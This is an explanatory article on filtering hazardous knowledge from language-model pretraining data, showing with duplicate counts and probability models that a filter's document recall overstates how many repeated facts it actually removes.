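# Repeated hazardous facts in training data: why a filter's document recall overstates what it removes

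## What a hazard filter removes and what its recall counts

A large language model, a program that generates text, gets most of its knowledge from the documents its developer trains it on. Some of those documents contain information that could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network, so several developers filter them out before training. They usually judge a filter by its document recall, the share of hazardous documents that it catches. But the same fact can appear in many documents, and a filter removes the fact only if it catches all of them. A filter that catches 98% of the hazardous documents may therefore leave far more than 2% of the hazardous facts in the training data.

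### Pretraining, and why developers filter before it

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-specialists how developers build a language model in stages. The developer first collects text from across the internet and removes duplicates and some harmful material. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, until it predicts text well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model for use, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer.

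A developer could leave dangerous knowledge in the base model and teach the model in post-training to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that this gives little protection because users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to defeat the safeguard, or with finetuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Researchers have also tried unlearning, which alters a trained model to erase particular knowledge, but a few steps of hostile finetuning bring the knowledge back. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, write that it is hard to eliminate harmful content through unlearning without damaging the model's other abilities.

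The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that downstream users can modify such a model however they like, and the developer cannot take back the copies. If the model never learned a fact, an attacker has to find it elsewhere and supply it. This is still possible, and in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) object to filtering because users can put the missing knowledge back by finetuning.

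Most leading developers now do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. OpenAI, for example, filtered the pretraining text of two open-weight models for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to its *gpt oss* documentation. It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for the earlier GPT-4o. Outsiders can check little of this work. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' statements about filtering in 2025 and found none with precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had evaluated the result.

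### How a filter decides

A hazard filter scores each document and deletes those that score above a threshold. The scoring can be simple: one of the six methods that Chen and colleagues tried used a list of hazardous names and measured how densely those names occurred in each document. A classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, costs more to run. The best classifier in their tests ran on a large commercial model and was too expensive to apply to a whole pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller one.

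O'Brien and colleagues combined the two approaches on a corpus of about 410 million documents. They used a language model to extract technical terms from papers on the unwanted subject, then pruned these to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the total, stayed in the corpus without further review. The stricter version of the filter removed the other 8.42%, roughly 35 million documents. The milder version sent them to a classifier, which scored long documents in chunks and rejected the entire document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

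The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. In the final stage of training, where O'Brien and colleagues used a separate and more scientific collection of text, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the documents and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%.

Nearly all hazard filters keep or delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford argue that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless text, so they filter individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead. A hazardous document is a training document that states at least one fact the developer wants the model not to learn. A fact here is the smallest item of knowledge that can be counted separately, either one statement or one step of a procedure. Any document that states a fact counts as a copy of it, whether it uses the same words, paraphrases them, translates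 them or mentions the fact in passing.

### Precision, recall and F1

The usual scores for a filter come from research on search engines, where they measure how many of the relevant documents a search returns. For a hazard filter, "relevant" becomes "hazardous" and "returned" becomes "removed". Suppose a corpus holds 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, and a filter sorts them as follows.

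| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter removes | 980 | 420 | 1,400 |
| Filter keeps | 20 | 98,580 | 98,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision (P) is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 980 / 1,400, or 70%. Recall (R) is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 980 / 1,000, or 98%. The miss rate (m) is 1 − R, or 2%.

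Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of a filter when hazardous documents are rare. The filter in the table is 99.56% accurate, but a filter that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, a textbook chapter on these measures, makes the same point about search, where normally over 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query.

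Recall on its own is no safer, since a filter that deletes the whole corpus has a recall of 100%. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two scores:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the table, F1 is 2 × 0.70 × 0.98 / 1.68, or about 82%. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is closer to the lower of its two inputs. Deleting the whole corpus would give a precision of 1%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 2%, while the ordinary average would be just over 50%.

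F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a developer may care more about recall, because keeping a hazardous web page may do much more harm than removing a harmless one. The textbook chapter gives a weighted form of the measure for such cases. Rathi and Radford set their threshold where F1 was highest, except when they were studying the threshold itself. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more harmless text so that they would miss less hazardous text.

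Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. To estimate precision, a developer reads a sample of the removed documents and counts the harmless ones. Estimating recall requires finding the harmful documents that the filter missed, which are scattered among everything it kept. In the table there are 20 misses among 98,600 kept documents, so a random sample of a thousand would most likely contain none. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) had this problem with a classifier it used to mark harmful web documents for added commentary instead of deleting them. Both of the paper's audits sampled only documents that the classifier had already scored as harmful, so they showed that precision was low but could not measure how many harmful documents had scored below the cut-off.

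### WMDP, the usual proxy benchmark

To measure a filter's recall, a developer needs a collection of documents already known to be hazardous or harmless. To see whether filtering worked, the developer also needs a test of what the model knows. Publishing a collection of truly dangerous facts for either purpose would be dangerous, so researchers instead use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge close to the hazardous kind.

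The usual benchmark is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li and colleagues. Its questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry cover precursors, neighbours or components of the knowledge that would do real damage. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. According to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, the current version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

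Every question offers four answers, so blind guessing scores 25%, and a model with that score has shown no knowledge of the subject. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the filtered model's margin above 25% by the unfiltered model's margin. If a hypothetical model scored 45% without filtering and 35% with it, the margin would have shrunk from 20 points to 10, and filtering would have removed half of the measured knowledge.

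Even the 25% floor is somewhat optimistic, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. They also had three language models answer from the options alone and removed the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868 as a harder test. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

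The benchmark also comes with labelled documents. For biology, these are 24,453 papers that contain the proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used part of this material to build their blocklist and held back another part to test it. On the held-back documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%, and they concluded that it was probably removing the vast majority of proxy documents from the training corpus too.

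Recall on the test set may not hold for the whole corpus, because almost all the labelled documents are scientific papers, or versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the same knowledge could appear in news stories or other kinds of text. They also report a recall of 98.21% on a larger set that includes ordinary web documents, but they picked those documents from among the ones the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist therefore could not miss any of them, which is enough to explain the small rise in recall. How well it catches a passing remark in a forum thread is still unknown.

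(Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents at all and generated theirs with a language model, which leaves a similar distance between the test and the real corpus.)

### One fact in ten documents

Suppose all these difficulties are solved and a developer knows the document recall exactly. Suppose also that ten documents in the corpus state that tarnite, an invented mineral, melts at 312 °C, which is also invented. Nine are data sheets, encyclopaedia entries and lecture notes on minerals, and the filter removes all nine. The tenth is a long forum thread about pottery kilns in which somebody mentions the melting point in half a sentence. The thread scores below the filter's threshold, so it stays in the corpus.

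Document recall, R, is 9 out of 10, or 90%, but the melting point of tarnite is still in the training data. Fact-level removal, K, is the share of facts with no surviving copy, which here is zero out of one, or 0%. Whether a single surviving copy is enough for a model to learn the melting point is a separate question.

Document recall and fact-level removal come apart for two reasons, and it helps to keep them separate because they call for different corrections.

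Document recall counts a fact once for every document that contains it. Suppose 100 documents contain eleven hazardous facts, with one fact in 90 of the documents and the other ten in one document each. A filter that catches all 90 copies of the common fact and misses the ten rare ones has a document recall of 90%, but it has removed only one of the eleven facts. If the filter instead catches only the ten rare facts, its recall drops to 10% even though it has removed ten of the eleven. Document recall can therefore overstate or understate the share of facts a filter removes, depending on which facts it misses.

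*Evaluation of text classification*, a Stanford NLP textbook chapter, distinguishes two ways to average a score across classes. Microaveraging pools the decisions on all documents before computing the score, while macroaveraging computes a score for each class and then takes the plain average. In the chapter's example, one class has a precision of 0.5 and another, five times as large, has 0.9. The macroaverage is 0.7, but the microaverage is 0.83 because the larger class carries more weight. Document recall is a microaverage with facts in place of classes, so facts that appear in more documents carry more weight.

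Macroaveraging would correct the weighting but still give the wrong answer for tarnite. Recall for that one fact is 90%, so the average over it is also 90%. But a fact is removed only when all its copies are removed, so catching nine copies out of ten leaves the fact in the data.

Document recall can overstate the share of facts removed even when every fact has the same number of copies. Suppose ten facts appear in ten documents each, with one fact per document, and the filter misses ten of the 100 documents. Recall is then 90%. If the misses include one copy of each fact, no fact has been removed, but if all ten are copies of the same fact, nine of the ten facts have been removed. With equal numbers of copies, the share of facts removed can never exceed document recall, and how far it falls short depends on which documents the filter misses.

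Both effects occur only when facts are repeated. If each hazardous document states only one fact and no two state the same one, every fact counts equally toward recall, and catching a document removes its fact. The 20 hazardous documents that the filter in the table kept would then hold 20 of the 1,000 facts, so a 2% miss rate would leave exactly 2% of the facts behind.

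## How many documents carry the same fact, and in what forms

How hard a fact is to filter out depends on how many copies it has and how similar they are. A filter treats ten web pages with identical text the same way, so it removes all of them or none. If ten people have each described the fact in their own words, the filter could miss any of the ten versions, and a single miss leaves the fact in the data. Researchers have counted both identical and reworded copies, but mostly of harmless facts such as quiz answers and place names.

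### Kinds of copy, from mirrors to passing mentions

Suppose a laboratory measures the melting point of tarnite, the invented mineral, and publishes it in a paper. The most exact copies of that paper are mirrors, the same page at several web addresses. Developers also create such copies when they merge overlapping datasets. *Zyda* (2024), which describes a training corpus assembled from several public datasets, reports that a very large number of the duplicates among its papers from the preprint server arXiv came from peS2o, another collection of scientific papers with the same origin. A filter should treat identical copies identically, but it can remove one and keep the other if the two datasets contain different text conversions of the paper, one of which lost its tables, or if the developer set a different threshold for each dataset.

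Syndicated articles and lightly edited pages differ by a few words. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two news items that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". A classifier gives such pages almost the same score, so it removes one and keeps the other only when their scores are close to the threshold. A keyword filter is more sensitive to small edits. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues let a document through if it contained fewer than two listed terms, so cutting one sentence could determine whether the document got through.

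A quotation or an abstract repeats part of the paper in a different context. The abstract may give the melting point but leave out the method, which contains most of the technical vocabulary used to detect hazardous text. The harmless sentences around a quotation on a hobby blog lower the score of the whole page. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this dilution by scoring long documents in chunks, though a chunk that contains the quotation can still be mostly harmless text.

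Reviews and textbooks reword the fact, and they may use a different name for its subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia's redirect pages to collect alternative names, including birth names (Edson Arantes do Nascimento for the footballer Pelé), abbreviations, spelling variants and common mistakes. A blocklist that has only one name for a substance will miss a textbook that uses another, and a classifier trained on research papers may give a low score to a textbook's plainer prose.

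Translation changes nearly every word, so an English blocklist can match a Chinese translation only if the translator left some terms in English. The blocklist will probably miss all the Chinese copies.

A table or a list of questions and answers may contain the fact without stating it in one sentence. In a table of 200 minerals, "tarnite" is in one cell and "312" in another, and the other 199 rows cover other minerals. On a question-and-answer page, the question names the mineral and the reply gives only the temperature. If the filter splits the page between the question and the reply, neither chunk contains the whole fact.

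The copy least like the original is a passing mention of the fact in an otherwise harmless document, such as half a sentence in a forum thread about pottery kilns. Nearly all of the thread is about kilns, so a filter that scores documents by their general subject is unlikely to remove it.

These explanations are inferences from how filters score text. O'Brien and colleagues measured recall over whole sets of documents, so their results do not show how their filter treated different copies of the same fact.

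### How much text repeats

Exact copies are the easiest to count. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) computed a short code, or hash, from each document's text and counted documents with the same hash as duplicates. About 50% of the documents in RedPajama, a public training corpus, were duplicates by this test. The share was over 60% in another corpus, The Pile, which did not surprise them because its makers had deliberately included some sources more than once. This method misses copies that differ by even one character, because any change to the text changes the hash.

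Lee and colleagues looked for looser matches in four datasets. They counted two examples as near-duplicates if they shared many short word sequences and one could be turned into the other by changing less than a fifth of the text. They also searched for passages of at least 50 tokens that were repeated word for word, which finds quotations inside documents that are otherwise different.

| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate examples | Tokens in repeated passages |
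|---|---|---:|---:|
| C4 | Web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | News articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | Single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The last figure for LM1B is low because 90% of its examples are shorter than 50 tokens and could not match. The makers of C4 and RealNews had already removed some duplicates, so the table covers only those that remained. All four datasets date from 2013 to 2020, so these rates are a poor guide to the corpora that developers use now.

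Lee and colleagues found that most of the near-duplicate clusters in C4, 1.8 million of them, were pairs. But 280 clusters had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had 250,933. They also found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times in the training data.

However, near-duplicate rates don't measure how often a fact is repeated. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 and Wiki-40B was computer-generated, with only the names, dates or products changed. In one pair from C4, the first page advertised flights from Halifax to Basel and the second from Maui to Dubrovnik. A website that generated a page for every mineral could have thousands of nearly identical pages, which would form one cluster even though each gave a different melting point.

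Text matching also misses facts restated in different words. Lee and colleagues note that two documents rarely express an idea in identical words unless one derives from the other or both quote the same source. Counting reworded versions of a fact therefore requires a method that compares meaning.

### Counting documents per fact

The best-known method of this kind comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found that models answer questions better when more training documents contain the answer. To test this, they needed to count those documents for each question.

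The researchers ran an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a reference database, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five datasets. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and produced a record of which entities appeared in each document. They then took questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and chose one entity from each question and one from its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" these are Dante Alighieri and Florence. The count for the fact is the number of documents that contain both entities. The method relies on an earlier finding that a text that names both entities in a fact often states the fact.

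TriviaQA questions often had between 100 and 100,000 matching documents in The Pile. For a retraining experiment, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all documents that matched any of 100 questions from each range of document counts, which removed about 30% of C4. Removing every possible copy of even a few hundred facts can therefore also remove a lot of harmless text if many of those facts are common.

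These counts include many documents that are not copies. Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 TriviaQA questions, read one matching document for each, and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant but not enough, and the rest nothing relevant. They count both of the first two groups as correct, for a precision of about 60%. A copy has to state the fact, so only the first group, about one third, counts here. If that share is the same for rare and common facts, 100 to 100,000 matching documents correspond to roughly 33 to 33,000 copies.

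Some features of the method make the facts look more common than they are. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no matching documents, since a zero was likely to be a linking error. When a question named several entities, they chose the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. Quiz writers also tend to ask about well-known things. But the method also undercounts, because the linker misses copies that refer to Dante only as "the poet", and reading a sample of the matches cannot show how many it missed.

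The count also depends on the unit. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also counts documents, using Dolma v1.7, the corpus behind the open model OLMo. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both entities appear in the same sentence. Counting by sentence misses facts spread over two sentences, while counting by document includes pairs of unrelated names. Very long documents add many such pairs. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in The Pile is an encyclopedia of more than 28 million tokens.

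Translations are harder still to count. Kandpal and colleagues used only the English part of ROOTS, their one multilingual dataset. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* covers several languages by searching for each fact's subject and object as written in each language. This works well for Chinese because the Chinese names for France and Paris, for example, are unlikely to appear in text in another language. Both names are spelled the same in English and French, so the search counts documents in those two languages together.

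Facts that are common in one corpus tend to be common in the others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by their counts in each of the five datasets, the rank correlation between any two datasets ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 (1 would mean identical order). Someone without access to a developer's training data could therefore probably use a public corpus to learn which facts have many copies, though the exact counts would differ. A reference database is a much worse substitute. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities occur in Dolma and in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and found a rank correlation of only 0.255.

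### Searching a corpus for copies

Linking every entity in a corpus is slow, but someone interested in one fact can use a search index instead. Elazar and colleagues built a search tool that counts the documents containing a word, a phrase or a combination, such as both "tarnite" and "312". *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* took its counts from this tool. Infini-gram finds exact sequences of tokens. Its successor, described in *Infini-gram mini* (2025), searches the raw characters through a compressed index. It builds that index 18 times faster than the best earlier software of its type and uses about a third of the memory, which makes it realistic to index collections of a petabyte (a thousand terabytes).

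A search for the phrase "tarnite melts at 312 °C" would find the mirrors and direct quotations of that sentence, but it would miss most rewordings and all translations. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured a related problem, how much a search misses when it looks for an entity by name. The researchers labelled the mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. For 1,000 entities, they compared searches that used these labels with searches for the name as a string of text. The labels found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search.

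Searching for every known name, rather than only the standard one, made the results worse in tests because many names are ambiguous. "The Queen City" is a nickname for Buffalo, New York, and for other places, while "Buffalo" can mean the city, the animal or the football team. Further down the search results, the share of correct passages stayed above 97% with the labels, but fell to 84% in a search for the standard name alone and to 27% in a search that included aliases and ignored capital letters.

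The labels depend heavily on Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which human editors add and which reliably identify entities. Most other web text has nothing comparable, so counts from a general training corpus are likely to contain more errors than counts based on these labels. A string search can therefore establish that a copy of a hazardous fact has survived, but finding no match is weak evidence that none has.

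### Why a few facts have most of the copies

Names in ordinary text follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 441 million mentions of China in OLMo 2's training corpus, about 65 times the 6.8 million mentions of Luxembourg. One document may contain many mentions, so these counts don't measure the number of documents or facts.

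The number of Wikipedia links to an entity gives a rough idea of how many documents mention it, because editors usually link a subject only the first time an article mentions it. Gottesman and colleagues published these counts for about 4.3 million entities with at least one link.

| Links to the entity | Number of entities | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 993,000 | 23% |
| 2 to 10 | 2.2 million | 51% |
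| 11 to 100 | 967,000 | 22% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 141,000 | 3% |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 | 0.3% |

Nearly three quarters of these entities have ten links or fewer, and together they account for at most a fifth of the 115 million links. Facts must be rarer still, because the number of articles that state a fact about two entities cannot exceed the number that mention the less common one, and is usually far smaller. The high counts for TriviaQA are consistent with this because The Pile is far larger than Wikipedia and quiz questions favour well-known subjects.

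The skew probably arises partly because writers repeat whatever background their readers need. Introductory chemistry books, lecture notes, encyclopaedias and exam guides all explain what a melting point is. The melting point of tarnite matters to far fewer people and might appear only in the original paper and the few papers that cite it. Copying widens the difference, because people are more likely to mirror, quote and translate pages that have many readers.

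With counts this uneven, the average number of copies is not much use. If 990 of 1,000 facts have two copies each and the other ten have 5,000 each, with one fact per document, the average is about 52 copies, although 99% of the facts have only two. The ten common facts account for 96% of the documents, so a filter that caught only those documents would have a document recall of 96% but would remove only 1% of the facts. A developer therefore needs to know how many facts have one copy, how many have two, and so on.

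### What is known about hazardous facts

None of these counts is for hazardous facts, and the closest figures count hazardous documents instead. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged about 35 million documents, but a document can contain two listed terms without stating anything dangerous. The number of labelled biology papers that come with WMDP does not show whether a typical fact appears in one of them or in hundreds.

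The general pattern suggests that the number and form of the copies depend on what the developer counts as hazardous. Suppose that tarnite were dangerous. Its chemical family might appear in thousands of textbooks, course notes and encyclopaedia entries. A particular cooling rate that keeps it from cracking might appear in one paper, its abstract and a doctoral thesis. If the developer wants to remove only details like the cooling rate, most facts on its list will have few copies, mostly in technical documents of the kind that filters are trained to catch. If the list includes the chemical family, the filter also has to find thousands of copies in many forms, some of them in documents that nobody would call dangerous.

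Even a specialist detail may have several copies. A single paper can enter the corpus as a preprint, as a journal article and through two overlapping datasets, such as arXiv and peS2o in *Zyda*. Most of these versions will have nearly the same text, so a filter will usually catch or miss them together. A later review that summarises the paper will be worded differently, so the filter may miss it even when it catches the paper.

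One could start by counting the copies of each fact in WMDP, but the counts might be too high for the details a developer most wants to remove, because knowledge that is safe to publish has probably appeared in more places.

The method of Kandpal and colleagues would also need changes, because it works for facts that connect two named things, such as a poet and a city. Many hazardous facts are likely to be quantities, conditions or steps in a procedure, and an entity linker has no database entry for "312 °C" or "cool it slowly before opening the kiln". A person or a language model would have to read each candidate document and decide whether it states the fact. A developer that did this could publish the number of facts with one copy, two copies and so on without revealing any of the facts.

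## From document recall to the share of facts that survive

To estimate how many facts survive a filter, a developer needs the filter's recall, the number of copies of each fact, and an assumption about which copies the filter misses. The simplest assumption is that misses are independent, so missing one copy of a fact doesn't change the filter's chance of missing another. Real filters don't behave quite like this, but the calculation is easy and gives a baseline for the harder cases.

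### One fact with k copies

Suppose ten people have each described the melting point of tarnite in their own words, and the filter has a recall of 98%, about what O'Brien and colleagues measured for their blocklist. The filter catches the first document with probability 0.98, the first two with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%, and all ten with probability 0.98^10, or 81.7%. The melting point is gone only if the filter catches all ten, so it survives with probability 18.3%. For a recall of R and k copies:

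chance that the fact survives = 1 − R^k

Each copy survives with probability m = 1 − R, so the expected number of surviving copies is k·m.

| Copies (k) | Chance that the fact survives at R = 98% | Expected surviving copies |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.2 |
| 35 | 50.7% | 0.7 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 1 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 2 |
| 500 | 99.996% | 10 |

For rare facts, the chance that at least one copy survives is close to k·m, where k is the number of copies and m is the share of hazardous documents the filter misses, because two copies of the same fact seldom survive together. For common facts, this chance levels off near 100%, while the number of surviving copies keeps growing with k. If the filter misses 2% of hazardous documents, a fact with 50 copies has one surviving copy on average. There is still a 36% chance that none survive, which is offset in the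 average by cases where two or three do.

Gatterbauer worked out the same formula in *Estimating Required Recall for Successful Knowledge Acquisition from the Web* (2006), but to estimate how much of the web a program has to read to learn most of the facts on a subject. He used the example of Shizuka Arakawa's gold medal in figure skating at that year's Winter Olympics, for which Google returned about 10,000 pages. He estimated that reading 0.01% of the relevant pages would probably be enough to learn of it. By the formula, a reader who saw a random 0.01% of 10,000 copies would find at least one with probability 63%. A filter with 99.99% recall would leave a language model the same 63% chance of seeing a fact repeated 10,000 times.

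### The recall needed to remove a fact

A developer can also start from an acceptable chance of survival, s, and solve for the recall:

R = (1 − s)^(1/k)

To hold survival at 5%, a filter needs a recall of 95% for facts with one copy, about 99.5% for facts with ten copies, 99.95% for 100 copies, and 99.995% for 1,000 copies. The permitted miss rate is roughly the survival rate s divided by the number of copies k, so it falls to a tenth when the number of copies rises tenfold.

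For a fact with 100 copies, a filter with 98% recall would have to cut its misses by a factor of about 39, to reach about 99.95% recall. It would also be hard to tell whether the filter had reached that level. O'Brien and colleagues' larger test set had 10,809 documents labelled as hazardous, and a filter with 99.95% recall would miss about five of them. Chance could easily add or remove two or three misses, which would change the estimated miss rate by about half.

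### A corpus with uneven counts

Most corpora contain facts with very different numbers of copies. Let α_k be the share of facts that have exactly k copies. Fact-level removal is then the average of R^k over all the facts:

K = Σ α_k R^k

Gatterbauer (2010), in *Rules of Thumb for Information Acquisition from Large and Redundant Data*, proved the equivalent result for a reader who samples a random fraction r of the documents. On average, the reader sees a share 1 − Σ α_k (1 − r)^k of the facts. Here the model corresponds to the reader, and r is the filter's miss rate.

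Strictly, his formula describes a very large collection. In a small one where the number of surviving documents is fixed, slightly more facts survive than it predicts. If two facts have two copies each and exactly two of the four documents survive, the expected share of facts that survive is 83%, but the formula gives 75%. With 1,000 documents and two copies of each fact, the difference is negligible.

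In a hypothetical corpus, each document contains one of 1,000 facts. Of these facts, 700 are obscure details with two copies each, 250 have 20 copies each, and 50 are textbook facts with 500 copies each.

| Copies per fact | Facts | Documents | Missed documents at R = 98% | Surviving facts at R = 98% | Surviving facts at R = 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 700 | 1,400 | 28 | 27.7 | 13.9 |
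| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 100 | 83.1 | 45.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 500 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 31,400 | 628 | 160.8 | 109.1 |

At 98% recall about 161 facts survive, so K is about 84%. That is about eight times the 20 facts that would survive if the share of surviving facts equaled the 2% miss rate. Halving the miss rate to 1% removes about 52 more facts, nearly all from the first two groups. The number of surviving common facts, out of 50, hardly falls until recall is far higher. At 99.9% recall about 26 facts survive, 20 of them common. To leave only 20 of the 1,000 facts, the filter would need about 99.93% recall, missing only 23 of 31,400 documents.

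At 98% recall, putting the average number of copies, 31.4, into 1 − R^k predicts that 47% of the facts will survive, but the true figure is 16%. Common facts raise the average, but each counts as only one surviving fact, however many of its copies the filter misses. Gatterbauer's 2006 paper approximates the surviving share as the average number of copies times the sampled fraction, which here is the fraction of documents the filter misses. This works only when even the most common facts are unlikely to survive. At 99.99% recall it gives 3.14 surviving facts per 1,000, against a true 3.08, but at 98% it gives 628, against a true figure of about 160.

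The survival rate also depends heavily on how many facts have a single copy. Gatterbauer's 2010 paper works through three common versions of the Zipf distribution, in which half to two thirds of all facts have just one copy. With a miss rate of 2%, his formulas give a surviving share of between 5% and 8%. This is two and a half to four times the naive estimate of 2%, but much less than in the mixed corpus above, where every fact had at least two copies.

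Gatterbauer tested his predictions on real collections. His rule of thumb was that a random 20% of Zipf-distributed data reveals less than 40% of the facts. A 20% sample of about 140 million keyword tags from the bookmarking site Delicious came close, revealing about 40% of the distinct keywords. A 20% sample of 5.4 million links between web domains revealed 60% of the domains, because the less-linked domains did not follow the distribution. A developer therefore can't safely calculate K by assuming a Zipf distribution, because the counts of rare facts affect the answer most and are where real data departs furthest from that distribution.

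If a model needs τ copies to learn a fact, the developer should count facts with fewer than τ survivors as removed. Gatterbauer's formula for samples that contain a fact several times gives this version too:

K = Σ α_k × (chance that fewer than τ of k copies survive)

If misses are independent, that chance is the sum of C(k, j) m^j R^(k−j) for j from 0 to τ − 1, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies from k. With τ = 5, a value chosen only for illustration, the two-copy facts in the mixed corpus can no longer survive, and the 20-copy facts almost never do. About 49 of the 50 common facts still have at least five copies left, so K rises from 84% to 95%, and nearly all the remaining facts are textbook ones.

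### When misses fall together

The same arithmetic applies to preserving data. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers an archive whose owner adds one hard drive a year, each in a separate location. A single drive with a constant annual risk of failure is certain to fail eventually, but adding one copy a year is enough to give the data some chance of lasting forever. The paper warns that independent failure is a strong assumption, since one disaster might destroy all the drives. For a filter, the equivalent is a weakness that affects every copy of a fact.

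Suppose the blocklist has no entry for tarnite because the mineral has a different name in the papers used to build the list. The filter may then miss most documents about tarnite, though it catches nearly all documents about other minerals. This makes misses on copies of the same fact correlated, so 1 − R^k no longer gives the chance that the fact survives. The correlation is strongest among near-identical pages, which the filter usually removes or misses together.

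Experiments on classifier error have mostly left this out. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse filter by flipping its token labels at random, although they describe real labels as noisy "in systematic ways". When the error rate was low, a small increase made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less and less. The curve 1 − R^k has a similar shape, steep at first and then flat. The resemblance is only suggestive, because they measured how well models predicted medical text and also flipped harmless labels to hazardous. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, leaves open how sensitive its method is to subdomains that the classifier misses entirely.

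A standard way to model correlated misses is the beta-binomial distribution. Instead of giving every document the same miss rate, it gives each fact its own miss rate, q, and the filter then misses each copy of that fact independently with probability q. The values of q vary between facts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two parameters, a and b, set its shape:

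a = m(1 − ρ)/ρ  
b = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ

Here m is the average miss rate, with every fact counted equally, and ρ is the correlation between misses on two copies of the same fact. As ρ approaches 0, the miss rates of different facts converge and the formula reduces to the one for independent misses. As ρ approaches 1, the filter tends to catch either all the copies of a fact or none.

For m = 0.02 and ρ = 0.2, a is 0.08 and b is 3.92. The filter catches the first copy of a fact with probability b/(a + b), or 98%, as before. But a caught copy is a sign that the filter handles this fact well, so the chance of catching the second rises to (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), or 98.4%. If it has caught the first 49 copies, it catches the fiftieth with probability 99.8%. A missed copy is a sign of the opposite, and the chance of missing a second copy jumps from 2% to 21.6%. Multiplying the successive chances of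 a catch gives the chance that the fact is removed:

chance that no copy survives = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

For 50 copies this is 80.4%, so the fact survives with probability 19.6%, compared with 63.6% when misses are independent. Even a small correlation of ρ = 0.05 lowers the survival probability to about 39%.

The chance that exactly j copies survive is C(k, j) × B(a + j, b + k − j) / B(a, b), where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the probabilities in a beta distribution add up to 1. Adding the terms for every j at or above a learning threshold gives the chance of reaching that threshold.

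| Surviving copies out of 50 | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 1 | 63.6% | 19.6% |
| At least 2 | 26.4% | 13.6% |
| At least 3 | 7.8% | 10.5% |
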